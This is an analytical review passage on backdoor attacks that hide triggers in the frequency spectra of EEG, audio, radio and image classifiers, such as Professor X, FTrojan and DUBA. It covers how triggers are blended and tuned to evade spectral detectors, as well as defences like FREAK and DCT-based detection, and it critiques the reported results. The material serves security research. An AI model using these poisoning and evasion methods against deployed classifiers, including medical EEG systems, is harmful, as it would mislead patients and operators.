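For electrode $e$ and frequency index $k$, let $A_e[k]$ be the amplitude in the clean recording and $A^t_e[k]$ the amplitude in the trigger. At the selected electrodes and frequencies, the new amplitude is

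$$A'_e[k]=(1-\alpha)\,A_e[k]+\alpha\,A^t_e[k].$$

All other amplitudes stay the same. The attacker combines the new amplitudes with the clean recording's phases, not the trigger's, and applies the inverse DFT. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.8, and the attacker alters half of the electrodes and a tenth of the frequencies.

Suppose a window of 200 samples has an amplitude of 10 and a phase of 60° at one selected frequency, where the trigger has an amplitude of 30. Blending changes the amplitude to $0.2\times10+0.8\times30=26$ and keeps the phase at 60°. With the same change at the mirror index, the sinusoid at this frequency grows from a height of 0.10 to 0.26, and its peaks don't move.

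A second recording with an amplitude of 50 at that frequency would end up at 34, so the same trigger strengthens the sinusoid in one recording and weakens it in the other. After the blend, both amplitudes are close to the trigger's, and the difference between them falls from 40 to 8.

The waveform that the attacker has to add therefore depends on the recording, and the attacker needs the whole window to compute it, as with FreqBack. Unlike FreqBack, Professor X requires no access to the model at that point, only a Fourier transform and the stored trigger.

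### Learning where to blend

There are about $4.65\times10^{17}$ ways to choose 31 of 62 electrodes, far too many to try. Liu and colleagues use policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a network's choices more likely when they earn a high reward. For each choice of electrodes and frequencies, they poison some data, train a fresh EEG classifier and compute

$$R=\mathrm{CA}+\lambda\,\mathrm{ASR}+\mu\,\mathrm{dis}(\mathcal{M}_f)+\nu\,\min(\mathcal{M}_f).$$

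CA is clean accuracy, and $\mathcal{M}_f$ is the set of chosen frequency indices. $\mathrm{dis}$ is the smallest distance between any two indices in the set, and $\min$ is the lowest index. The weights are $\lambda=2$, $\mu=0.3$ and $\nu=0.005$. The search runs for 250 rounds, and the attacker keeps the choice with the highest reward.

In Liu and colleagues' example, the chosen indices are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the smallest distance between indices is 1 and the lowest index is 2. With a clean accuracy of 50% and an ASR of 80%, the reward would be $0.5+1.6+0.3+0.01=2.41$.

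The first two terms reward a backdoor that works and leaves ordinary performance intact. The distance term spreads the trigger over the spectrum, so filtering out one band leaves part of the trigger in place. Without this term, filtering out everything above 30 hertz reduced the attack's success rate to chance. The last term pushes the trigger towards high frequencies, where Liu and colleagues expect people to mistake it for environmental noise.

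These two aims compete, since a trigger confined to high frequencies has less room to spread. All the recordings are one second long, so neighbouring indices are one hertz apart. Widening the smallest gap by one hertz adds as much to the reward as raising ASR by 15 percentage points, while raising the lowest frequency by one hertz adds as much as raising ASR by 0.25 points. The weights therefore favour spreading the trigger out.

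The example contains an error that could matter. It assumes a window of ten samples, in which index 9 mirrors index 1, the lowest frequency above zero. A search that numbered frequencies this way could mistake low frequencies for high ones. But the collapse under the 30-hertz filter suggests that the actual search did find high frequencies.

### Clean labels and several targets

Professor X, by Liu and colleagues, is a clean-label attack, which is harder to carry out than most attacks. Meng and colleagues used false labels, so the network could fit a mislabelled trial only by learning the pulse. In Professor X the labels are correct, so a network can learn to label a seizure recording "seizure" from the seizure itself and needs the trigger less. When the attacker later adds the trigger to a recording from another class, the trigger must override that recording's own features, a conflict that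 the poisoned samples never contained.

Using several target classes also makes the attack harder, because with four classes each trigger appears in only about a quarter of the poisoned samples and the network must tell the four triggers apart. In return, the attacker can choose any output during the attack, and an expert who compares the poisoned recordings with their labels should find no mismatch. Liu and colleagues were thinking of epilepsy data when they considered such checks, because specialists recognise a seizure by its spikes and sharp waves.

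### Results on three EEG tasks

The tests covered three tasks. In the first, the classifier had to recognise three emotions in 15 people watching videos. In the second, called motor imagery, it had to identify whether nine people were imagining moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. In the third, it had to classify each second of recordings from 23 epilepsy patients as before, during or after a seizure, or far from any seizure. The victim models were EEGNet, a deeper convolutional network called DeepCNN, and an LSTM. Liu and colleagues tested on people whose recordings they had not used for training or poisoning. For the epilepsy data, they divided the recordings into ten groups and treated each group as one person.

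They adapted four simpler attacks to several targets for comparison. PatchMT overwrites the start of the window with a constant, and PulseMT adds pulses like those of Meng and colleagues. CompMT scales the whole signal down. AdverMT uses the spatial filters from *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows the best result among these four attacks.

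| Task and model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, Professor X | ASR, Professor X | ASR, best comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, EEGNet | 47.7 | 53.5 | 85.7 | 77.8 (PulseMT) |
| Emotion, DeepCNN | 49.7 | 53.4 | 83.2 | 59.6 (PulseMT) |
| Emotion, LSTM | 50.6 | 51.9 | 95.4 | 82.4 (PulseMT) |
| Motor imagery, EEGNet | 32.7 | 32.3 | 100.0 | 86.5 (CompMT) |
| Motor imagery, DeepCNN | 30.1 | 31.5 | 100.0 | 88.7 (CompMT) |
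| Motor imagery, LSTM | 26.4 | 26.4 | 96.6 | 54.8 (CompMT) |
| Epilepsy, EEGNet | 50.8 | 47.7 | 94.4 | 81.0 (PulseMT) |
| Epilepsy, DeepCNN | 44.3 | 46.9 | 82.8 | 88.5 (PulseMT) |
| Epilepsy, LSTM | 46.2 | 44.4 | 86.5 | 80.4 (PulseMT) |

Professor X had the highest ASR in eight of the nine tests, and clean accuracy never fell by more than about three points. However, Liu and colleagues, unlike Meng and colleagues, count recordings that already belong to the target class. They also try every class as the target for every recording, so a model that ignores the triggers would still have an ASR of one third with three classes and one quarter with four. The 83.2% for DeepCNN on emotions is about three quarters of the way from that baseline to 100%.

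The perfect scores on motor imagery come from classifiers that hardly work on clean recordings. The LSTM's accuracy was 26.4%, and guessing would give 25%. A network that learns little from clean recordings will probably learn any regular pattern that goes with a label. For example, PatchMT's crude constant trigger reached 82.4% with EEGNet on motor imagery but only 38.2% on emotions.

AdverMT stayed close to chance throughout, but the original attack needs control over training, which Liu and colleagues removed to match their own attacker. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original attack.

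### What the learned search contributes

The comparison attacks always altered the first half of the electrodes, whereas Professor X learned which ones to alter. When Liu and colleagues picked electrodes and frequencies at random for EEGNet, the ASR was 77.1% on emotions, 85.7% on motor imagery and 72.1% on epilepsy. Learning the electrodes and frequencies instead raised these rates by 8.6, 14.3 and 22.3 percentage points. A genetic algorithm also reached 100% on motor imagery but did less well on the other two tasks and took about six times as long.

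With random choices, Professor X did slightly worse than the best comparison attack on two tasks and clearly worse on epilepsy, assuming that all these tests used the same poisoning rate. Much of the trigger's power came from the search, and using real spectra did not make it unusually powerful. The case for borrowing from real signals therefore depends on whether it makes the trigger harder to detect.

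The search also bears on the claim that a trigger should fit the model. Its gains are far larger than the 0.6 points that the heatmap added to FreqBack, perhaps because the reward measures ASR directly. Yet electrodes and frequencies learned on one architecture also worked on the others. ASR was at most 6.9 points lower than with choices learned on the victim's own architecture, and sometimes slightly higher. Good choices seem to depend more on the task than on the network.

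Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the published algorithm computes the reward on the test set and keeps the best of 250 choices. If the same recordings produced the final results, the success rates are somewhat too high. The search also trains each trial classifier on the clean training data as well as the poisoned samples. A data provider who sees only their own recordings would need a substitute for that clean data, and Liu and colleagues tested a change of architecture but not of dataset.

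### Uncertain poisoning rates and a missing control

It is unclear how much data the attacker must poison. The main results are labeled with a poisoning rate of 40%, but the comparison of search methods repeats the same EEGNet figures with a rate of 10%. A third set of results shows lower success rates at 10% (71.8% on emotions and 73.4% on epilepsy), so the repeated figures probably come from 40% poisoning.

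Even so, 40% is unlikely to be the poisoned share of the training set, because all the poisoned samples come from one person. In the emotion task, that person's recordings make up at most about 8% of the training data, unless some appear several times. The figure may instead mean that the attacker altered 40% of that person's recordings, or about 3% of the training set, which would make the attack considerably more impressive.

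Another table gives an ASR of 36.7% on motor imagery, whatever share of electrodes the attacker alters. The main results give 100% for one of these settings, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

The evidence also has a gap like the one in the FreqBack experiments. A seizure trigger contains the amplitudes of a real seizure, so even an unpoisoned classifier might classify a blend as a seizure more often. Liu and colleagues list an ASR of exactly 33.3% or 25.0% for unpoisoned models. These are the values expected from a model that ignores the trigger, and they look like theoretical baselines rather than measurements.

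Two other results still suggest that the backdoor is real. The unpoisoned motor-imagery models could barely classify complete recordings correctly, so a tenth of the frequencies could hardly have given them enough information to produce an ASR near 100%. On the other two tasks, ASR rose with the poisoning rate, from 56.6% at the lowest rate to 84.9% at the highest on emotions and from 66.7% to 94.4% on epilepsy. ASR would not rise this way if the models' responses were unrelated to poisoning.

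### Related attacks on EEG and other signals

*PoisonEEG* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack with the same three stages as Professor X. The attack has a single target class, and the team tested it on emotion recognition and motor imagery but not on epilepsy. All four authors also worked on Professor X, so the paper is not an independent replication. PoisonEEG looks like the simpler version, though it is not certain which paper the team wrote first.

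*Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (2025), from a different group, combines a spectral trigger with a method for selecting the channels to which the model is most sensitive, which draws on the idea of fitting the trigger to the model. On data from public brain-computer interface competitions, the attack averaged an ASR of 97.12% with a clean accuracy of 85.16%. The datasets differ, but these victim models were far more useful than the motor-imagery classifiers in the Professor X tests, so the result is more relevant to systems that someone might deploy.

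*GDBack* (2026) reverses Professor X's approach in an attack on speaker identification. It uses an all-pass filter, which shifts phases without changing the amplitude of any frequency. The backdoored network responded only to a narrow range of filter settings. Moving the filter's centre frequency to 3,500 or 4,500 hertz reduced ASR to 0.90% and 1.50% respectively, and larger moves reduced it to zero. The trigger is artificial, but it shows that a network can learn a backdoor from phase alone, so inspecting only amplitudes would reveal little.

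In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) attack radio models that identify how a transmitter encodes its signal. They build the trigger from a typical example of a class and principal components, the main directions in which signals vary. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) mentions an earlier clean-label attack on these models, which hides information in the frequency bands of a wavelet transform. Nobody appears to have published an attack that blends real amplitude spectra in vibration, radar or electrocardiogram data.

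Researchers have tried similar methods on images. *3S-Attack* (2025) extracts a trigger from the spectrum of a genuine image of the target class, using the regions a preliminary model relies on most. *FreqDoor* (2026) blends amplitudes and keeps the clean phase, as Professor X does, to attack models that process images and text together. It also tests a trained backdoor with the trigger restricted to one frequency band at a time. On one model, InstructBLIP, the ASR was 50.4% for low frequencies, 4.0% for middle frequencies and 3.2% for high frequencies, though the high-frequency changes were much harder to see.

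This is consistent with the success of Professor X at high frequencies. The FreqDoor models learned a trigger that covered more of the spectrum and were then tested with only part of it, whereas Liu and colleagues trained and tested with the same frequencies. Still, the FreqDoor result suggests that attackers may have to accept a weaker trigger to make it invisible.

### Is a blend of real spectra realistic?

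One sound part of the argument for Professor X is that a blended amplitude always lies between two amplitudes from real recordings. The spectrum of a single second of EEG also has large jumps between neighbouring frequencies, so a borrowed value will seldom stand out. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, a paper on removing backdoors from EEG models, that brain activity differs between regions and between people. An attacker can therefore spread a trigger over many electrodes and let it pass for individual variation.

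But parts that are natural on their own can be unnatural in combination. Some adults are 1.90 metres tall and some weigh 45 kilograms, but very few have both that height and that weight. A blend can have this problem in at least three ways.

Neighbouring electrodes on the scalp pick up overlapping activity, so their amplitudes tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two neighbours have amplitudes of 10 and 11 at some frequency, and the attacker alters only the first. With the trigger from the earlier example, the amplitudes become 26 and 11. Each value may be ordinary for its electrode, but the difference between them is unusual. Altering both electrodes would bring their amplitudes closer to the trigger's pattern but leave their relative timing unchanged from the clean recording.

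Within a single channel, a signal's shape also depends on amplitude and phase together. A sharp spike forms when many frequencies peak at the same moment. If an attacker gives a quiet recording the amplitudes of a seizure but keeps the recording's own phases, the result may not contain the seizure's spikes. Liu and colleagues defend the blend by pointing out that the trigger and recording come from the same class. That is true of the poisoned training data, but usually not during an attack.

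The third problem appears only when someone compares many recordings. With $\alpha=0.8$, blending shrinks the differences between recordings at the selected frequencies to a fifth of their normal size, and the variance to a twenty-fifth. Poisoned recordings of one class are therefore far too similar at those frequencies, even if each looks normal on its own. A defender would still have to search for the affected electrodes and frequencies.

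A blend of this kind may deceive a person or a simple statistical check, but it can't be perfectly realistic if the backdoor works. A model that reliably gives triggered recordings the attacker's label must be detecting something that separates them from ordinary recordings of their true class.

Liu and colleagues support their claim with a t-SNE map, which places similar samples close together in two dimensions. They take it to show that blended recordings stay within the real data while recordings with pulses do not. Such a map can easily hide a difference confined to a few electrodes and frequencies. Professor X also got past four general backdoor defences, but none of them examines the spectrum of the input. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) says that clean-label EEG poisoning through the Fourier transform defeats both label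 checks and spectral inspection, but it is a review and reports no new test. Liu and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would train a classifier to separate blended recordings from untouched ones using all the electrodes and both phase and amplitude.

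## The case that spectra expose triggers, as tested on image models

Image researchers have trained classifiers to separate triggered inputs from clean ones by their spectra, a test that Liu and colleagues did not run on their EEG recordings. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found that many well-known triggers leave strong traces at high frequencies. Their detector flagged 98.50% of triggered images on average, although it had not been trained on any of the test triggers. This is the best evidence that spectra reveal triggers, but it covers only attacks published by 2020, and later attackers designed theirs to evade the detector.

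### Why triggers stand out in natural images

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and sharp edges are rare, so most of the energy is at low spatial frequencies, which describe slow changes across the picture. Averaged over many photographs, the strength of a frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 2, though sensor recordings need not follow this curve. If a photograph's strength is 1,000 at frequency 1, it is about 2.5 at frequency 20. A trigger with a strength of 5 at both frequencies would hardly change the photograph's strength at frequency 1 but would be twice as strong as the photograph at frequency 20.

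Zeng and colleagues measured spectra with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. For a row of $N$ pixels $x[n]$, the coefficient at index $k$ is, up to a scaling factor,

$$C[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{N}\Big(n+\tfrac12\Big)\right).$$

To transform a whole image, one applies the formula along the rows and then along the columns, so each coefficient has two indices. Unlike DFT coefficients, these are real numbers with no separate phase.

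Small patches, such as the white square in the early attack BadNets, have broad spectra for the same reason short pulses do. Other triggers are high-frequency noise. Generative networks enlarge small images in steps, which leaves regular high-frequency artefacts in the triggers they make.

Zeng and colleagues also found high frequencies in images from the Blend attack, which mixes a faint second picture into each image. They attribute this to the combination of two unrelated pictures, but the sharp outlines of the second picture, a Hello Kitty cartoon, are a more likely cause. The DCT is linear, so a weighted sum of two pictures with little high-frequency content also has little.

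### A detector trained on imitation triggers

The detector is a classifier that uses an image's DCT to label the image clean or altered. To train it, Zeng and colleagues altered clean images by adding a white or coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow, or a faint copy of another image. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the training set had 50,000 clean images and 50,000 altered ones, and the classifier had six convolutional layers. A linear classifier was enough for face photographs 224 pixels wide.

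The same method applied to pixels instead of DCT coefficients detected only 26% of triggered CIFAR-10 images on average. The DCT is invertible, so the pixels contain the same information, but the transform arranges it so that a small network can more easily learn to tell triggered images from clean ones.

Half of each test set was clean, so the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flagged can be calculated from the published accuracies and detection rates. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 90.5% and overall accuracy was 94.1%. The detector must therefore have classified $2\times94.1-90.5=97.7\%$ of clean images correctly and flagged 2.3%. The table gives percentages averaged over the triggers in each test, with false alarms calculated this way. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, TSRD contains Chinese traffic signs, and PubFig contains faces.

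| Detector trained on | Tested on | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 2.3 |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 98.1 | about 12 |
| PubFig | PubFig | 99.5 | 1.4 for most triggers |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.2 | about 63 |
| CIFAR-10, then adjusted with 100 clean GTSRB images | GTSRB | 91.2 | about 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 95.7 | about 76 |
| CIFAR-10, then adjusted with 100 clean TSRD images | TSRD | 92.9 | about 25 |

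A false-alarm rate of 12% is a serious problem when triggers are rare. If 10 of 1,000 traffic signs carry a trigger, the detector will flag nearly all 10 along with about 120 clean signs. On unfamiliar kinds of image, it flagged most clean images. A small adjustment helped, but detection of Blend on GTSRB then fell to 45.7%. A defender needs plenty of clean data similar to what the model will receive.

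Zeng and colleagues describe the detector as requiring no prior knowledge of the attack, which is only partly true. It was not trained on the exact triggers, but the altered examples in its training data resemble known types of attack, with white rectangles close to the BadNets square and blended images close to Blend. The team also chose six layers after comparing networks on the test triggers. With five layers, the detector flagged only 77.3% of BadNets images.

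### The smooth trigger

Zeng and colleagues made the first reply themselves by looking for a trigger without high frequencies. Simply passing existing triggers through a low-pass filter worked poorly. On CIFAR-10, the filtered triggers had an average ASR of 75.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%.

Their better method starts from a blank trigger and a classifier trained on clean data. For each image that the classifier does not yet assign to the target label, the method computes the pixel change that would push the image towards that label, applies a low-pass filter to the change and adds the result to the trigger. It then checks which wrong label the trigger produces most often and makes that the new target. It repeats these steps until the trigger fools the classifier often enough. The attacker then poisons a training set with the finished trigger.

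With a poisoning rate of 10%, the smooth trigger reached an ASR of 97.3% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by only one percentage point. The network learned the trigger within about one pass through the data, while its training accuracy was still below 30%. On GTSRB the ASR was 97.9%. The original detector flagged 55.3% of the triggered traffic signs, so an attacker would still succeed about 41% of the time.

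Zeng and colleagues then retrained the detector on images with the smooth trigger. When used to reject suspicious inputs, it cut ASR to 19.7% on CIFAR-10 and 13.3% on GTSRB. It also flagged an average of 89.4% of images with other low-pass-filtered patterns that were not in its training data, whereas a detector retrained on one of those simpler patterns detected only that pattern. Training on the hardest trigger seems to help the detector generalise, probably because images with that trigger lie closest to clean ones. The result against the smooth trigger is less impressive because the defender already had that trigger.

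### FTrojan and a few chosen coefficients

Attackers can also put triggers at high frequencies but make them very small, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) do with FTrojan in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*. FTrojan separates an image's brightness from its colour, because people notice small colour changes less. It then divides the two colour channels into 32×32-pixel blocks and changes two DCT coefficients in each block, one at a middle frequency and one at the highest.

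The added magnitude is 30 on the small images. With the usual scaling, each coefficient changes a colour value by at most $30\times2/32\approx1.9$ on a scale of 0 to 255. The trigger is a fixed pattern, so an attacker can compute it once and add it directly to the pixels.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, FTrojan averaged an ASR of 99.7% over five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. (The paper gives 98.78% and 0.56 points for this version, but those figures average all the versions in its table.) On CIFAR-10, a single trigger at the coefficient (28, 28) had an ASR of 99.9%, while one of the same size at the lower frequency (8, 8) reached only 13.7%. Photographs have strong low-frequency content, which probably drowns out a small trigger there. This is a problem for attackers, because a weak trigger is easiest for a network to learn at the frequencies where clean images hide it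 least.

Wang and colleagues tested whether images' frequency spectra expose FTrojan. They ran three standard outlier detectors on the images' DCT coefficients. Of the images ranked most unusual, about 5 to 6% were poisoned, hardly more than the 5% in the whole dataset. These detectors score how unusual an image is overall, and changing a few of its thousands of coefficients has little effect on that score. A classifier trained on examples, like Zeng and colleagues', might do much better.

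*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), a more recent paper, tests a very simple trained detector on a variant of FTrojan whose trigger differs from image to image. The detector is a linear classifier trained on the logarithms of Fourier amplitudes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on triggered and clean images, was 58.7% when the training examples came from the same attack and 52.5% when they came from another. Guessing would give 50%. The paper warns that a stronger detector might succeed. Zeng and colleagues' comparisons support the warning, because on CIFAR-10 a linear detector flagged only 28.4% of BadNets images, while the six-layer network flagged 90.5%.

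Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the trigger by smoothing the training images. The mildest Gaussian filter cut FTrojan's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 26.4%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.4 points. A more elaborate denoiser, BM3D, brought ASR below 20% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. They take these losses as evidence of a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness, though some defenders might accept the smaller loss with BM3D.

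### Picking frequencies by model sensitivity

FTrojan uses the same coefficients for every model. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, Hammoud and Ghanem instead select the frequencies that cause the most errors in a clean network. They find these with a heatmap like FreqBack's, except that it counts errors rather than measuring loss. The trigger replaces an image's Fourier coefficients at those frequencies with fixed values, one for each colour channel. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack reached an ASR of 99.4% without lowering clean accuracy.

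Their comparison of frequencies is better evidence for fitting triggers to the model than FreqBack's ablation, because it reports the size of the change. The size is measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A higher PSNR means a smaller change to the pixels, and an increase of 10 decibels means the change has a tenth of the energy. The table gives results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The PSNR for the most sensitive frequencies comes from the attack's main test on the same type of network.

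| Frequencies altered | PSNR (decibels) | ASR, 1% poisoned | ASR, 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 47.3 | 87.7% | 98.0% |
| Random, first choice | 47.6 | 53.9% | 60.5% |
| Random, second choice | 46.6 | 56.9% | 66.1% |
| Least sensitive, small change | 51.2 | 22.6% | 56.0% |
| Least sensitive, large change | 31.2 | 0.3% | 92.8% |

For changes of about equal energy, the sensitive frequencies raised ASR by more than 30 points. On the least sensitive frequencies, even a change with about 40 times the energy failed at the lower poisoning rate. It succeeded at the higher rate, so a network can learn to respond to frequencies it previously ignored, but the attacker has to alter more images, and more visibly. The jump from 0.3% to 92.8% also suggests that results are unstable near the point where a backdoor starts to work, and a few repeated runs would have helped.

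Hammoud and Ghanem argue that inspecting an input's Fourier transform may not reveal the attack, because the attacker can choose the fixed values freely. This is plausible for a single image. But triggered images would all have nearly the same coefficients at the chosen frequencies, so a defender could compare many images and look for such clusters. Hammoud and Ghanem do not test this.

Two proposed defences alter the spectrum without having to find the trigger. One is JPEG compression, which rounds DCT coefficients, most coarsely at high frequencies, so small changes disappear. The other is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, losing fine detail. Either one reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

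Both defences failed once the attacker prepared for them. If the training set also contains triggered images that have passed through JPEG compression or the autoencoder, the model learns to recognise what remains of the trigger. A backdoor trained this way still had an ASR above 80% under compression strong enough to lower clean accuracy by 10 points.

### Examining the model's response

Heatmaps of the poisoned networks suggested another kind of defence. They showed that networks with triggers at random frequencies had become sensitive at scattered points that matched the trigger, and that networks with triggers at the least sensitive frequencies had changed even more. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023) built on this in *Don't FREAK Out* with FREAK, a detector that examines which frequencies a model relies on when it classifies a particular image.

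For each image, FREAK computes how strongly the score of the predicted class responds to a small change in the amplitude at each frequency. It marks the 5,000 frequencies with the largest values and compares their layout with the average layout for 32 clean images, using the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how much must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. FREAK uses another 128 clean images to estimate how much the distance normally varies, and flags any image whose distance is abnormal.

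The tests used ImageNet and included FIBA, which blends the low-frequency content of a trigger picture into other images; SIG, which adds faint sinusoidal stripes; and WaNet, which bends the image slightly.

| Attack | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| Hammoud and Ghanem's attack | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| BadNets | 96.6% | 2.7% |
| FIBA | 90.2% | 5.3% |
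| SIG | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| Blend | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| WaNet | 2.3% | 2.0% |

FREAK detected the two high-frequency attacks almost perfectly, however small the changes to the image. An attacker can make a trigger faint, but the attack works only if the model still responds to it, and FREAK tests for that response. It did less well on FIBA, which Hammoud and colleagues attribute to FIBA's use of low frequencies that a clean network also relies on.

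The failures on Blend and WaNet are more damaging. Both attacks work, yet the model seems to rely on much the same frequencies for them as for clean images. An attacker who knew about FREAK could imitate this or, if they controlled training, penalise the model for relying on new frequencies. Hammoud and colleagues' main experiments include no such attacker, so it is unclear how well FREAK would work against one. The defender also needs clean images for comparison and full access to the model.

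### Hiding in pixels and spectra at once

Other attackers tried to evade both visual and spectral inspection. DUBA, the attack in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), takes fine detail from a fixed picture of a dog's ear and mixes it into the image. It then computes a Fourier transform and replaces the altered amplitudes with those of the clean image, so only the phases carry the trigger. Professor X does the reverse, altering the amplitudes and keeping the clean phases.

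DUBA's next step mixes the result with the clean image in the DCT domain. Gao and colleagues point out that mixing two images after one DCT is the same as mixing their pixels, and apply the DCT twice to achieve a deeper fusion. But two linear transforms in a row are still linear. If $p$ is the altered image, $c$ the clean one and $\lambda$ the mixing weight, their two rounds of mixing give

$$\lambda\big(\lambda p+(1-\lambda)c\big)+(1-\lambda)c=c+\lambda^2(p-c).$$

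The step multiplies the trigger by $\lambda^2$, so at the paper's setting of $\lambda=0.7$, the trigger shrinks to 49% of its original size. The attack also hides random parts of the trigger. It uses a weaker trigger in the training data than at test time, so the poisoned images are harder to find.

Gao and colleagues tested DUBA against the detector from Zeng and colleagues. The detector scored 91.7% on BadNets images and 96.4% on Blend images, close to the original results on CIFAR-10, but only 69.0% on WaNet, 58.2% on FIBA and 49.96% on DUBA. Gao and colleagues conclude that DUBA bypasses the detector, but they give no false-alarm rate. If 49.96% is the accuracy on a balanced test set, the detector did no better than chance. If it is the share of triggered images flagged, and false alarms were as rare as the 2.3% in the original CIFAR-10 tests, the detector still caught about half of DUBA's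 images. Gao and colleagues also don't report testing a detector retrained on DUBA images, although Zeng and colleagues used retraining to deal with the smooth trigger.

Other attacks with the same aim differ mainly in how they find the trigger. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) describes a search for which DCT components to alter and how much to add to each, using a substitute classifier to evaluate the candidates. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) presents a network that generates triggers for object detectors. Smoothing in the DCT domain removes the high-frequency part of these triggers and spreads them over the whole image.

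### Phase shifts

If defenders look for unusual amplitudes, an attacker can leave the amplitudes almost unchanged and shift phases instead. *Phase Shift-Based Covert Backdoor Attack Strategy in Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that does this in the colour channels, at middle and high frequencies. The attack discards triggered images that differ too much from their originals on a standard measure of perceived similarity. With 2% of GTSRB poisoned, it reached an ASR of 99%. On CIFAR-10, its ASR ranged from 94.2% to 99.3%, depending on which frequencies it shifted.

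The paper argues that advanced defences can detect amplitude changes and that phase shifts avoid this detection. The defences it names examine the model's neurons, its predictions or the image regions it attends to, but not the input's spectrum. The paper therefore leaves the argument untested, and it calls for dedicated frequency-domain detectors.

There is also reason to doubt it. A phase shift is invisible to a detector that uses only Fourier amplitudes, but not to one that uses the DCT. Take a row of pixels that consists of the cosine at DCT index $k$, and shift its phase by $\varphi$. The coefficient becomes

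$$C[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{N}\Big(n+\tfrac12\Big)+\varphi\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{N}\Big(n+\tfrac12\Big)\right)=\frac N2\cos\varphi$$

for $k$ between 1 and $N-1$. A shift of 60° halves the coefficient, and the lost energy moves to other coefficients. A DCT detector therefore has something to work with, although a shift in a real photograph may be hard to tell from natural variation. DUBA provides some evidence that such detection is possible. In one test without the final mixing step, its images had the Fourier amplitudes of clean images, and the DCT detector still flagged about 65% of them.

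### Recent defences

Several newer defences don't need to define a suspicious spectrum. *Lite-BD* (2026) describes one that transforms a suspicious image and checks whether the model's label changes. If the trigger survives, the defence divides the spectrum into ring-shaped bands from low to high frequency, filters the image one band at a time and sends each version to the model. If filtering a band returns the label to the original class, that band contained the trigger. The defender needs only the model's outputs, not its parameters. A trigger with working parts in several bands might survive, since removing any one part would leave the others. FTrojan, which has middle- and high-frequency components, would be a natural test of this.

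*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses backdoors in models that many participants train together. The method measures which DCT band a small pixel-block trigger disturbs most, then adds noise to the high frequencies of clean images so that the model learns to ignore such disturbances. Like the imitation triggers of Zeng and colleagues, this noise prepares the defence for a particular kind of artefact, and a smooth trigger would have little energy at high frequencies.

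*3S-Attack* reviews another defence, which groups images by their frequency-domain responses. It separates poisoned from clean images without requiring knowledge of the trigger's shape or target label.

*FreqDoor* reports particular resistance to "spectral feature-based detection", but the detector, Spectral Signatures, examines singular values of a model's internal features rather than the frequencies of the input. Its near-chance performance on two of the FreqDoor models therefore does not show whether a Fourier or DCT detector would recognise the images. FreqDoor's test of JPEG compression is more relevant. Compression lowered the attack's ASR, but the attack remained effective on two of the models.

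As of 2026, it is therefore unsettled whether spectra reliably expose triggers in image models. The original detector is no longer a reliable defence, but the newer attacks have mostly been tested against spectral detectors that were untrained, very simple or unprepared for them. The strongest test would retrain a convolutional detector on each new attack and then let the attacker adapt to it.

### What evasion costs the attacker

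FTrojan's attacker did not need to change the trigger to evade outlier detection on DCT coefficients, since the standard version already escaped it. The original detector of Zeng and colleagues did force a change, to a smooth trigger. This trigger kept a high ASR, but Gao and colleagues describe it as visible in the image, as do Hammoud and Ghanem.

DUBA's attacker tried to avoid that drawback by weakening the trigger, but weakening it too much lowers the attack success rate (ASR). Gao and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 and kept the rest of the attack the same. Because $\lambda$ only scales the trigger in the mixing step, their results show how strong the trigger must be for the attack to work.

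| $\lambda$ | Remaining trigger size ($\lambda^2$) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 49% | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 95.4% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 70.1% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 20.0% |

Halving DUBA's trigger from its standard setting lowered the attack's success rate by less than 5 points. To make the attack unreliable, a detector would have to recognise much fainter triggers than the standard one, and Gao and colleagues do not report detection rates for the smaller sizes.

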